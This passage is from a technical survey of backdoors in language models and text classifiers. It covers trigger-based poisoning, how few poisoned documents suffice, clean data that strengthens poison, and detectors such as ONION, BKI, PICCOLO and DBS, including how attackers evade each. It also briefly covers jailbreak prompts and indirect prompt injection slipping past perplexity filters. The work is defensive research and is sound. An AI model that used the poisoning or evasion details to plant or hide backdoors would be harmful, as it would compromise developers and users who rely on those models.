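Deleting words in groups would solve this, but a 200-word review contains 19,900 pairs of words. Qi and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm that searches for a good combination of words to delete. When a news item contained five rare trigger words, the search lowered attack success by 79 points, compared with 48 for ordinary ONION. It also lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.4 for ordinary ONION. On film reviews, the search lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. They judged it no better overall and too slow for practical use.

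Triggers that are fluent sentences are even harder to spot. In the attack by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-2 continues each input with a new sentence, and training makes that sentence a trigger for that input only. For example, GPT-2 continued a complaint that a film had "not much of anything" with "No one is going to stop." The attack succeeded on 93.8% of film reviews without a filter and 93.1% with the ONION filter. GPT-2 both wrote the triggers and computed the perplexities, which favours the attacker because a different language model might give the sentences somewhat higher perplexities.

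In *OrderBkd* (Alekseevskaia and Arkhipenko, 2024), the trigger is an existing word moved to an unusual place, so the attack adds no words. The word is an adverb or, for some of the training examples, a determiner such as "the". The attack moves it to whichever new position gives the lowest perplexity. For example, changing "This is simply the most fun" to "Simply this is the most fun" raised the review's perplexity by only 0.4. In another review, the move lowered perplexity by 124.

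The table shows their results for BERT on film reviews.

| Trigger | Average change in perplexity | Success without ONION | Success with ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | +160 | 100% | 56% |
| Fixed sentence | −37 | 100% | 95% |
| Moved word | +58 | 88% | 86% |

In the model with the moved-word backdoor, the filter did more harm than good, lowering clean accuracy from 89% to 80%. The attacker had to poison 20% of the training data, though, and even without a filter the backdoored model was two points less accurate than a clean one. A word-by-word filter also finds little to delete when the trigger is a style or many ordinary words, as in LISM and BITE.

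### Filters in front of large models

Recent tests on larger models show the same pattern. *TrapVLA* (2026) applied ONION to fluent triggers in written instructions for robots. At a threshold of 0, the filter deleted part of the trigger in 4 of 148 prompts. At a threshold of −5, it did so in 57% of prompts but also altered 95% of clean prompts.

Perplexity filters do no better against fluent attacks that involve no backdoor. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one on more than 3,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 of the prompts succeeded. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), attackers hid instructions in data that Google's Gemini 2.0 retrieved. With a perplexity filter in place, three automated attack methods still succeeded 65%, 98% and nearly 100% of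 the time. With a defence based on a warning, the same methods succeeded at most 6% of the time.

Deleting suspicious words helps more when a trigger needs all its words, because losing one disables it. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* tested ONION against these composite triggers in large models. After filtering, the triggers still worked on 26% to 50% of news items, depending on the model, while several other attacks still worked at least 98% of the time. The need for every word also keeps users from setting off a composite trigger by accident.

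Even a single odd word is hard to flag in realistic prompts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested triggers such as "sudo" and "kerfuffle" in models that fill in many positions of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. With a 5% false alarm rate, a whole-prompt perplexity filter caught 10% to 35% of the triggers, and ONION caught 12% to 59%. In the coding test, the trigger was ONION's highest-scoring word in 84% of the poisoned prompts, but ONION flagged only 29% of them because many clean prompts contained a word that scored just as high.

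The detector that Wang and colleagues propose combines oddness with influence on the answer. It hides one prompt token at a time and computes

$$
\text{score}_i=\frac{m_i}{m_i+c_i}\times I_i .
$$

Here $c_i$ is the probability the suspect model assigns to the hidden token when the rest of the prompt is visible, and $m_i$ is the probability it assigns to that token when the whole prompt is hidden. $I_i$ measures how much hiding the token changes the model's first predictions for the answer.

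Suppose a recipe request starts with "sudo", with $c=0.00001$, $m=0.001$ and $I=4$. "Sudo" scores about 3.96. The word "recipe" also influences the answer, say with $I=2$, but it fits the prompt well. If $c=0.2$ and $m=0.0002$, "recipe" scores about 0.002.

This method caught 99.3% of poisoned prompts at the same 5% false alarm rate. Both factors were necessary, since influence alone caught 5% in one test and oddness alone caught 66% in another. The method also caught every tested prompt with the trigger "given", a word that occurs in 23% of ordinary coding instructions. It was weaker against a three-word phrase, catching only 61% of prompts in one of four tasks, because hiding one word leaves the other two visible. Its main limitation is that an ordinary left-to-right model cannot directly estimate a hidden token from the words on both sides.

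An operator who can only send queries might instead ask a classifier for a label and a short reason. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, do this and measure how much of the reason's wording comes from the input. If the trigger decided the label, the text may contain little to support it, so the reason uses less of the text's wording. On backdoored classifiers built from two 7-billion-parameter models, this check beat ONION and every other detector they tested on all five datasets. An attacker can get past it by also training the model to give convincing reasons. Liu and Zou added further checks for that case, which helped but did not solve the problem.

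### What a caught trigger is worth

False alarms matter more in daily use than in these tests, where half the inputs contain a trigger. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, ten of them with a trigger. A filter with Wang and colleagues' detection rates would catch nearly all ten, along with about 50,000 innocent prompts. The operator cannot refuse or read so many. ONION deletes a word and carries on, which is practical for all of them, but the deletion can change a prompt's meaning, especially if the word is a name or part of a program.

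One confirmed trigger is still very valuable because it removes the need to search the model. Wang and colleagues used the triggers they caught to repair the models, training each one on 512 ordinary prompts to give the same answer with the trigger as without it. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of quality. But this repair can begin only after someone has tried to use the backdoor, because it requires the trigger.

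## Looking for triggers in the training data

A developer who still has the training data can look for a trigger before anyone uses it, because the trigger appears many times in a poisoned dataset, almost always with the target label.

### Counting words and labels

The z-score that BITE uses to choose its trigger words can also help a defender find them. A word scores high if texts containing it have the target label more often than texts in the dataset as a whole. For the same imbalance, the score is higher when more texts contain the word. A common word with no link to the label usually scores between −2 and 2.

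Suppose a dataset has 6,920 sentences from film reviews, half of them positive. An attacker inserts "cf" into 69 negative sentences, 1% of the total, and relabels them as positive. The table compares "cf" with three words the attacker did not insert, using invented counts.

| Word | Sentences with the word | Labelled positive | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" (planted) | 69 | 69 | 8.3 |
| "superb" | 40 | 38 | 5.7 |
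| "cobbler" | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| "screenplay" | 100 | 53 | 0.6 |

All four sentences with "cobbler" are positive, but for a word with no link to the label this happens by chance one time in 16. If 1,000 such words occur four times each, about 60 of them will appear only in positive sentences. A trigger planted in four sentences would be hard to tell apart from them, though four sentences would probably be too few to plant a backdoor.

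"Superb" scores high because reviewers use it as praise. Its link to the positive label is real, but the z-score cannot distinguish a link created by honest writers from one planted by an attacker. Raising the threshold above 5.7 would exclude "superb" but also miss any trigger planted in 32 sentences or fewer. A person reading the list of high-scoring words would immediately see that "cf" doesn't belong there, but would have more trouble spotting BITE's triggers, such as "just" and "really".

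The score is also unreliable for rare labels. If a dataset covers 20 topics equally, each label has a 5% share, and a word that occurs in a single text scores 4.4 for that text's label. A defender therefore needs to set a minimum number of occurrences as well as a score threshold.

An attacker who uses a word-sequence trigger can weaken the signal by adding counterexamples that contain only some of the trigger words. If a word occurs in $N$ poisoned texts, all positive, and in $M$ counterexamples, half of them positive, its score in a balanced dataset is $N/\sqrt{N+M}$. With 100 poisoned texts, the score is 10 without counterexamples and 5.8 with 200. Just over 1,000 counterexamples bring it below 3.

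The full combination would still score 10, but the defender would have to test combinations to find it. A 20-word sentence contains 1,140 sets of three words. The whole dataset contains about 8 million, which a computer can count easily. IMDb's 25,000 training reviews, at about 230 words each, contain up to 50 billion such sets.

### Keywords that sway the model

A trigger affects a backdoored classifier more strongly than a word like "superb" does. A review can call the acting superb and still be negative, but a trigger overrides the rest of the review. Chen and Dai, who had earlier planted a fixed sentence in film reviews, used this difference in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*.

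The method, BKI for short, first trains a classifier on the suspect data. After each word, an LSTM updates a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$. For a text of $m$ words, the score of word $i$ is

$$
f(w_i)=\lVert h_i-h_{i-1}\rVert_\infty+\lVert h_m-h'_m\rVert_\infty ,
$$

where $h'_m$ is the final state after deleting the word, and the double bars stand for the largest change in any single number. The first term measures the word's immediate effect and the second its effect on the final result. BKI keeps the five highest-scoring words in each text as keywords.

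It then groups keywords by word and label. If a word is a keyword in $k$ texts with the same label, and its average score there is $\bar f$, its rank depends on

$$
g=\bar f\cdot\log_{10}k\cdot\log_{10}\frac{(0.1\,n)^2}{k},
$$

where $n$ is the number of training texts. The two logarithms mainly remove flukes. With 25,000 texts, their product is 0 for a word that is a keyword once, 4.3 for five times, 11.1 for 500 and 11.5 for 2,500. Among words that are keywords in hundreds of texts, the average score therefore largely decides the ranking. BKI deletes every text that has the top-ranked word among its keywords, and the developer trains a new classifier on the rest.

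Chen and Dai tested six trigger sentences on each of four datasets, poisoning 2% to 4% of the texts. BKI removed at least 91.8% of the poisoned texts in every test, and at least 90.4% of the texts it removed were poisoned. One word was enough to identify the whole sentence. For "time flies like an arrow", the top-ranked word was "flies" in three datasets and "arrow" in the fourth.

| Dataset | Attack success before BKI | Attack success after BKI |
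|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 98.0–99.8% | 9.7–14.7% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 97.4–100% | 0–2.1% |
| Newsgroup posts | 92.6–96.5% | 1.0–2.5% |
| Reuters news | 97.5–99.9% | 0.3–11.7% |

The remaining successes on IMDb are mostly ordinary mistakes, since a clean classifier also mislabelled about 13% of reviews.

BKI always picks a top-ranked word, even if nobody has poisoned the data, so a developer cannot tell from its output whether there was an attack. On clean datasets, it deleted between 0.9% and 6.9% of the texts. Accuracy fell most on newsgroup posts, by about three points.

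A version that scores pairs of neighbouring words produced fewer false positives but missed more poisoned texts in the worst case. With the trigger "no cross, no crown" in newsgroup posts, it found 82.6% of the poisoned texts, compared with 98.7% for the single-word version.

All these attackers used one fixed sentence and did not try to evade BKI. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, criticises the wider field for relying on toy datasets and unchanging triggers, and for seldom testing attackers who adapt to the defence.

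### Deleting words instead of texts

DeBITE, the defence that Gupta and colleagues published alongside BITE, uses only the z-score. It computes each word's z-score for every label and takes the highest. If that score is above 3, it deletes the word from the training texts but keeps the rest of each text. Gupta and colleagues chose the threshold according to how much clean accuracy they were willing to lose.

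At this threshold, DeBITE would delete "superb" as well as "cf". Clean accuracy on SST-2 fell by only about one point, presumably because most reviews express their opinion in several ways.

The table shows attack success on SST-2 when the attacker altered 5% of the training sentences and left all labels correct. CUBE is a clustering method.

| Defence | Biblical style | Rare sentence structure | Many ordinary words (BITE) |
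|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 49.9% | 66.2% |
| BKI | 27.8% | 48.4% | 65.3% |
| CUBE | 31.5% | 49.9% | 66.2% |
| DeBITE | 27.9% | 33.9% | 56.7% |

DeBITE helped most against the trigger that uses a rare sentence structure. Sentences with that structure open with a subordinate clause, so they probably share words such as "if" and "when", which become linked to the target label. BITE spreads its signal over many words, and those that stay below the threshold still have a combined effect. The word "actually" in the earlier example, with 80 positive sentences out of 130, scores 2.6, which is below the threshold, so it would remain in the data.

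BKI did little against the style and sentence-structure attacks because it looks for one decisive word. ONION, an input filter, made these attacks slightly more successful and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by three to four points.

Gupta and colleagues did not include a fixed rare token in this test, which DeBITE would detect much more easily. If one were planted in 5% of the 6,920 training sentences, its score would be about 18.6.

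### Clustering the examples

Cui and colleagues introduced CUBE in 2022. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes it as grouping all training examples by their internal representation in the model and removing the outliers. Because CUBE doesn't need word counts, it can in principle also detect triggers that consist of a style or a sentence structure.

The idea works best when the attacker has changed labels. A negative review with "cf" and a sincere positive review may both have the label "positive", but the model relies on "cf" to label the first and on the content to label the second. The poisoned reviews can then form a small, separate cluster.

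If the labels are correct, that difference largely disappears. A positive review with a few extra words is still a positive review, and its representation lies among those of the other positive reviews. Gupta and colleagues say this is probably why CUBE had no effect on any of the three attacks they tested.

Poisoned examples can also escape detection when there are very few of them. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* tested six label-changing attacks that poisoned only 0.3% of SST-2. CUBE lowered their success rates by 2 to 6 percentage points, for example from 52.8% to 47.7% for a BadNL trigger. A set of poisoned examples this small may not form a visible cluster.

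Poisoned examples are also harder to find in training data for generative models, because the answers vary much more than a classifier's labels. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested CUBE on Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with poisoned question-answering data. On one dataset, WebQA, the clusters had a negative silhouette score, which means that examples tended to lie closer to another cluster than to their own. CUBE flagged many clean examples as poisoned. Another method, GraCeFul, separated clean and poisoned examples much better on the same data, so the failure comes partly from how CUBE represents the examples.

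### Data without labels

Pre-training data has no labels, so to use a z-score, a defender must first choose a property of the text that follows a string, such as whether it is gibberish, German or insecure code. A film-review dataset has two labels to test, but there is no complete list of what an attacker might want a language model to write.

Triggers are harder to find in larger datasets. BKI runs the classifier once for every word of every text, which already means nearly 6 million runs for IMDb, and pre-training data can contain trillions of tokens. Counting strings takes less compute, but it also flags many harmless strings. If a billion different strings occur often enough to test, about 1.35 million would score above 3 by chance alone. A threshold of 8 would remove practically all of these, but not the licence notices, website menus and email signatures that are followed by the same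 text every time.

The poisoned part of the training data can be tiny. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

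The team measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

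Fine-tuning data is easier to search because each example has a request and an answer. In this experiment, the dataset contained equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger. If a defender sorted these requests into those with refusals and those with compliant answers, the trigger would appear only in the second group. With 250 requests of each kind, the trigger's z-score would be 15.8. But the defender would first have to think of sorting them this way.

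Writing gibberish is a harmless behaviour that researchers can measure without fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. The 2026 pre-training study by Hu and colleagues, in which 250 documents had no effect, suggests that some do. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pre-training backdoors persist through the later training stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related test with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

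Gibberish is also unusually easy for a data filter to catch. Several hundred random tokens in a row have very high perplexity, so a developer could find documents containing them without knowing the trigger. This would not work if the backdoor's target output were fluent text.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Mixing suspect data with plenty of clean data may not make it safer. In the pre-training experiments, clean data made little difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone does not.

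In their main experiment, they told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. The fine-tuned copy never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

Next, they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. The new model answered in German for 72.0% of the questions that mentioned Michael, and for none of the questions with other names or no name. The extra training steps did not explain this, because training on the poison alone for just as long still produced no German.

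The effect also appeared in three settings where the poisoned examples openly showed unusual answers.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured, with the trigger | Poison alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat a grading test | Gives misaligned answers to general questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
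| Marked pictures of the digits 0 to 4, labelled 7 | Reads other marked digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The dataset in the cheating experiment always had 970 examples. About 194 poisoned examples mixed with clean ones therefore had a larger effect than 970 poisoned examples alone.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task, such as continuing a list, and the trigger, such as "Michael", so these examples alone don't show which of them goes with the hidden trait. Training favours the smallest change that fits the examples, which is to link the trait to the task, because the task makes up most of each example. An ordinary chat question does not involve that task, so the trait stays hidden. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation.

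With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

$$
L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}} .
$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 3% without clean data, 37% with 1,000 perfectly matching clean examples and 76% with 100,000. If the clean task is unrelated to the poisoned one, $q$ is 0 and $L$ stays at 3%.

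The experiments broadly agree with the regression model. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In the cheating experiment, however, one set of general instructions still raised the misalignment rate to 9.7%. The regression model also does not explain why 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to plant the German backdoor in a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, without any clean data.

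A developer who tests a supplier's dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by adding good data of the same kind. Reading the number lists would not reveal the backdoor, and neither would a z-score based on the language of the answers, because none of the answers are in German. Searching for words that occur in only one supplier's data would flag "Michael". Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing sources, but they have not tested this. Their language-model experiments used only two small models and fine-tuning data they made themselves, so the size of the risk in pre-training is unknown.

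### Models that arrive without their data

All these methods require the training data, which people who download a finished model often do not have. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn about both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on coding agents. Either can lead to remote code execution, meaning an attacker's program runs on the victim's computer.

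*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists fine-tuned agent models on public hubs such as Hugging Face as possible carriers of backdoors. A malicious publisher who also releases a dataset could leave out the poisoned examples, and a downloader could not easily check that the dataset is complete.

Some backdoors involve no poisoned dataset. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Lazarus, the technique Zeng, Severi and colleagues used to backdoor a model by editing seven neurons, requires no retraining. The only evidence of such a backdoor is in the model's parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can find these edits by looking for anomalous weights.

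## Searching a classifier for an unknown trigger

Someone who has only the finished classifier can insert candidate strings into ordinary texts and look for one that forces the same label every time. The search time depends mostly on the trigger's length. The table assumes a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a computer that tests 1,000 candidates a second.

| Length of trigger | Candidates | Time to test them all |
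|---|---|---|
| One token | 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| Two tokens | 900 million | About 10 days |
| Three tokens | 27 trillion | About 850 years |

Newer models have larger vocabularies. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, count more than 3 quadrillion three-token strings for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Testing them all at the same speed would take over 100,000 years. Each string must also be tested on several texts, because one that flips the label of a single review may do so through a natural weakness in the classifier rather than a backdoor.

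### Trying every word

One-token triggers are easy to find. Kurita and colleagues tested every word in the vocabulary on a sample of texts, recorded how often each one flipped the label, and plotted this flip rate against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. A word such as "superb" may flip many labels, but it is fairly common, and most rare words flip few. A planted trigger is rare but flips many labels, so it stands apart on the plot.

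In the classifiers for film reviews and offensive posts, the five planted words had much higher flip rates than other rare words. They stood out less clearly in the spam classifier, where the attack had worked less well. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so testing each one on 100 texts takes about 3 million predictions, or less than an hour at 1,000 predictions a second.

This scan is enough when a single token can activate the backdoor. It may also expose a longer trigger if the attacker trained without counterexamples, because one word of such a trigger often works alone. Kurita and colleagues expected other multi-word triggers to require more sophisticated methods.

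### Replacing a word with a mixture

Defenders of image classifiers can search for a trigger using gradients instead of trial and error, a method called trigger inversion. They insert a patch into some pictures, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output, and adjust the patch until it forces a chosen label. This works because pixel brightness can change by small amounts, but words can't be adjusted this way because the model uses each token's number to look up a row in a table, and there is no row between two neighbouring numbers.

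A defender could adjust the embedding directly, but the result usually does not match any word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with the trigger "immensity". Optimisation produced an embedding that flipped the classification of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

PICCOLO adjusts a weighted mixture of words instead. So does DBS, a method by many of the same researchers, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, published the same year. If $e_j$ is the embedding of word $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its weight, the mixture is

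$$
e=\sum_j \alpha_j e_j,\qquad \alpha_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_j=1 .
$$

The weights can change gradually, so the search can use gradients again. When one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the mixture is a real word. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) explains that the two methods differ mainly in how they push the weights towards a single word.

For each possible target label $y$, the search looks for the mixture that minimises

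$$
L_{\text{inv}}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f(x\oplus e),\,y)\big],
$$

where $x\oplus e$ is a clean text with the mixture inserted, $f$ is the classifier's prediction, and $L$ is small when the prediction is $y$. A longer trigger needs one mixture per position. DBS uses ten. If the best loss for any label is below a threshold, DBS reports a backdoor.

### How DBS settles on one word

Little in the optimisation favours a single word over a blend of many. The classifier has only processed the embeddings of real words, so its response to a blend of thousands is largely arbitrary. Some blends flip the predicted label of every text, even in a clean model.

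DBS controls the blending with a number called the temperature, $\lambda$. Each word has an adjustable score $w_j$, which determines its weight:

$$
\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)} .
$$

The table shows the weights of three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
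| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

A low temperature almost forces the search to pick one word. But if the temperature is low from the start, small changes to the scores barely affect the mixture until one word suddenly replaces another. As a result, the search tends to get stuck on a real word that flips few labels.

DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is small, it halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search can escape a local minimum. A working trigger must have a very small loss, so DBS can reject any result with a large one, whereas in most optimisation problems nobody can tell whether a better solution exists.

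Shen and colleagues tested both parts of this procedure on 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each of three tasks. The full method classified 93% to 98% of the models correctly. When they did not lower the temperature, accuracy fell to about 60% because the search also found effective blends in 13 to 15 of the 20 clean models. When they lowered the temperature but never raised it again, accuracy was 85% to 90%, mainly because DBS missed more backdoors.

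### How PICCOLO uses part of a trigger

Tokenisation also makes the search harder. BERT's tokenizer splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". When Liu and colleagues used an older method to optimise three tokens separately, it found "im", "van" and "duty", which flipped only 70% of the sentences. PICCOLO instead assigns weights to whole words from a list of about 7,000 common ones, so the pieces of each word gain or lose weight together. This search found "immensity".

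PICCOLO next tests the words with the largest weights, alone and in pairs. If any word or pair flips more than 90% of the texts, it reports a backdoor. This test can miss long triggers. One model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair from it was effective. The words "discern", "belief" and "commentator" worked together, but "commentator" ranked only 330th in the search results. Testing every set of three among the top 330 words would take about 6 million tests.

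For such cases, Liu and colleagues developed a word-discriminativity test, which measures whether the classifier relies on a word's presence, even if that word alone cannot flip the label. Like BERT, most of the tested models summarise a text as a list of numbers before choosing a label. PICCOLO inserts the suspicious word into half of a set of sentences, then trains a linear classifier to tell from the summaries which sentences contain it. The linear classifier's weights $\theta_i$ show which numbers in the summary record the word's presence.

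PICCOLO then varies each number in the summary from its lowest to its highest usual value and measures how much the score for the target label changes. This gives the importance $I_i$ of each number. The final score is

$$
d=\sum_i \theta_i I_i .
$$

Suppose the summary has three numbers, and the weights for a word are 4, 1 and 0. If the importances are 5, 1 and 1, the score is 21. If the importances are 1, 1 and 5, the score is only 5, because the classifier mostly uses the third number, which carries no information about the word.

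Real summaries are much longer. PICCOLO reports a backdoor if the score exceeds 170. In the model with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193, while the most likely trigger word in a clean model scored 119. On one set of models, PICCOLO's accuracy was 90.7%. It fell to 76.9% without this test, and to 81.9% when PICCOLO searched for tokens instead of whole words.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

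The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA gave research teams large sets of models, about half of them backdoored, and scored the teams' detectors on models they could not see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives results as AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

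The Purdue University team, which developed PICCOLO and DBS, was the most consistent on text models. The table compares its results with those of a team from Indiana University that also used trigger inversion.

| Task | Date of round | Purdue | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment | April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Finding names in a text | May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
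| Answering questions | September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The March 2021 results are less informative because many test models had the same triggers as the example models. A detector could learn to recognise those triggers without being able to find new ones. PICCOLO ranked first in the April and May rounds, where this shortcut was not available.

In Shen and colleagues' own tests on TrojAI models, DBS was 95.4% accurate for sentiment, 91.6% for names and 90.5% for question answering. It took three to ten minutes per model. Shen and colleagues also repaired 60 backdoored models by training them to ignore the strings DBS found. In each task, average attack success fell from at least 95.7% to at most 9.1%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points.

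In 10 of the 12 backdoored models based on DistilBERT, PICCOLO placed at least one word of the real trigger among its ten most likely candidates. Both methods remained standard baselines, and *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) still treated them as the state of the art.

As with input filters, false alarms would outnumber correct ones where backdoors are rare. In the April round, PICCOLO detected 106 of 120 backdoored DistilBERT models and wrongly flagged 6 of 120 clean ones. If a hub had 10,000 models and ten of them had backdoors, the same rates would produce about nine correct alarms and 500 false ones.

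### Why clean models raise alarms

Words that are real evidence of a label cause false alarms in this search, as "superb" did in the training data. Liu and colleagues found that a search can easily produce a sequence of words that flips a clean sentiment classifier's prediction for every text.

Li and colleagues measured the problem in Flan-T5-small, a small Google language model that they fine-tuned on film reviews. They planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" and gave every token a margin score:

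$$
M_t(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(s\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\big].
$$

Here $z$ is the candidate string, $s$ is the true label of text $x$, and $t$ is the suspected target label. A score near −1 means the string almost always makes the classifier predict $t$.

The top tokens for "positive" included "Effective", "adept" and "Handy". The trigger word "seriously" ranked 830th, and the full trigger ranked 1,892nd among three-token strings. The best score was −0.999 in the backdoored model and −0.997 in a clean one, so it did not show which model had a backdoor.

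DBS and PICCOLO can reduce such false alarms by comparing the suspect model with a clean one and rejecting strings that also flip the clean model's predictions. Li and colleagues object that a defender who has a trustworthy model for the task could use that model instead.

Clean models can also have natural triggers, which they learn from misleading patterns in unpoisoned data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass because most pictures of cows also show grass. A similar case in text is "Videos Loading Replay", the phrase that Xu and colleagues found in a clean RoBERTa model.

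The Purdue team developed Ex-Ray, a check for natural triggers in image classifiers. It finds a small set of neurons that distinguishes two classes, so that swapping their activity also swaps the labels. If a suspected trigger works through many of the same neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%. A natural trigger is not evidence that the supplier tampered with the model, so it is a false alarm for a defender looking for tampering. However, an attacker who discovers the trigger can still use it.

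Rare tokens cause a further problem because some have unpredictable effects. Developers may build a tokenizer's vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training, which then does little to make their embeddings useful. Land and Bartolo (2024) investigated these under-trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that had its own token in older OpenAI models and led to bizarre answers.

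An under-trained token can resemble a planted one, since both are rare and can disrupt the output. But an under-trained token does not necessarily push every text towards the same label. In Kurita and colleagues' scan of film reviews, no other rare word had a flip rate close to those of the planted words.

### What the scanners miss

PICCOLO's list of common words excludes most under-trained tokens, but it also excludes the rare tokens that attackers prefer. Liu and colleagues tested this by planting triggers from outside the list. The table shows the share of backdoored models that PICCOLO detected with lists of different lengths. Each column covers 80 models.

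| Words on PICCOLO's list | Trigger from words 7,001–14,000 | Trigger from words 14,001–21,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 58% | 53% |
| 14,000 | 83% | 52% |
| 21,000 | 85% | 87% |

A longer list solves the problem if it includes the trigger, but it needs more memory. Liu and colleagues could not use a list of more than 21,000 words on their machine.

The token "mb" was not on PICCOLO's list, so PICCOLO could not recover it. It still flagged 39 of the 40 sentiment classifiers in which Li and colleagues planted "mb", and none of the ten clean ones. These classifiers were based on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Perhaps some listed words had a similar effect on the model. When a larger Qwen model was used to sort questions into seven topics, PICCOLO flagged none of the 20 models with "mb".

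An attacker can also make the search harder by training the model on incomplete triggers, as in the attack by Yang and colleagues, which gives the optimiser less information to guide it. In a test of this attack, DBS correctly classified 87.5% of 40 models. In similar tests, it reached 95% for a trigger based on sentence structure and 100% for one based on word substitutions. Shen and colleagues could see these results when they chose the detection thresholds, so all three figures may be somewhat too high.

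Shen and colleagues also tried an attack aimed directly at DBS, in which training stops improving the backdoor once its loss is fairly small. The strongest version reduced DBS's accuracy to between 55% and 65%, close to guessing, but it also reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 50%. They consider such an attack ineffective, but that rate may be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

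Some backdoors, such as BadPre, are planted before anyone has chosen a task, so the optimiser has no target label to optimise towards. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that PICCOLO barely converged on such backdoors, and predicts the same for DBS because it uses a similar search. Shen and colleagues suggest first training a classifier on top of the suspect model and then scanning the classifier. This provides a list of labels, but the result applies only to the task the defender chose.

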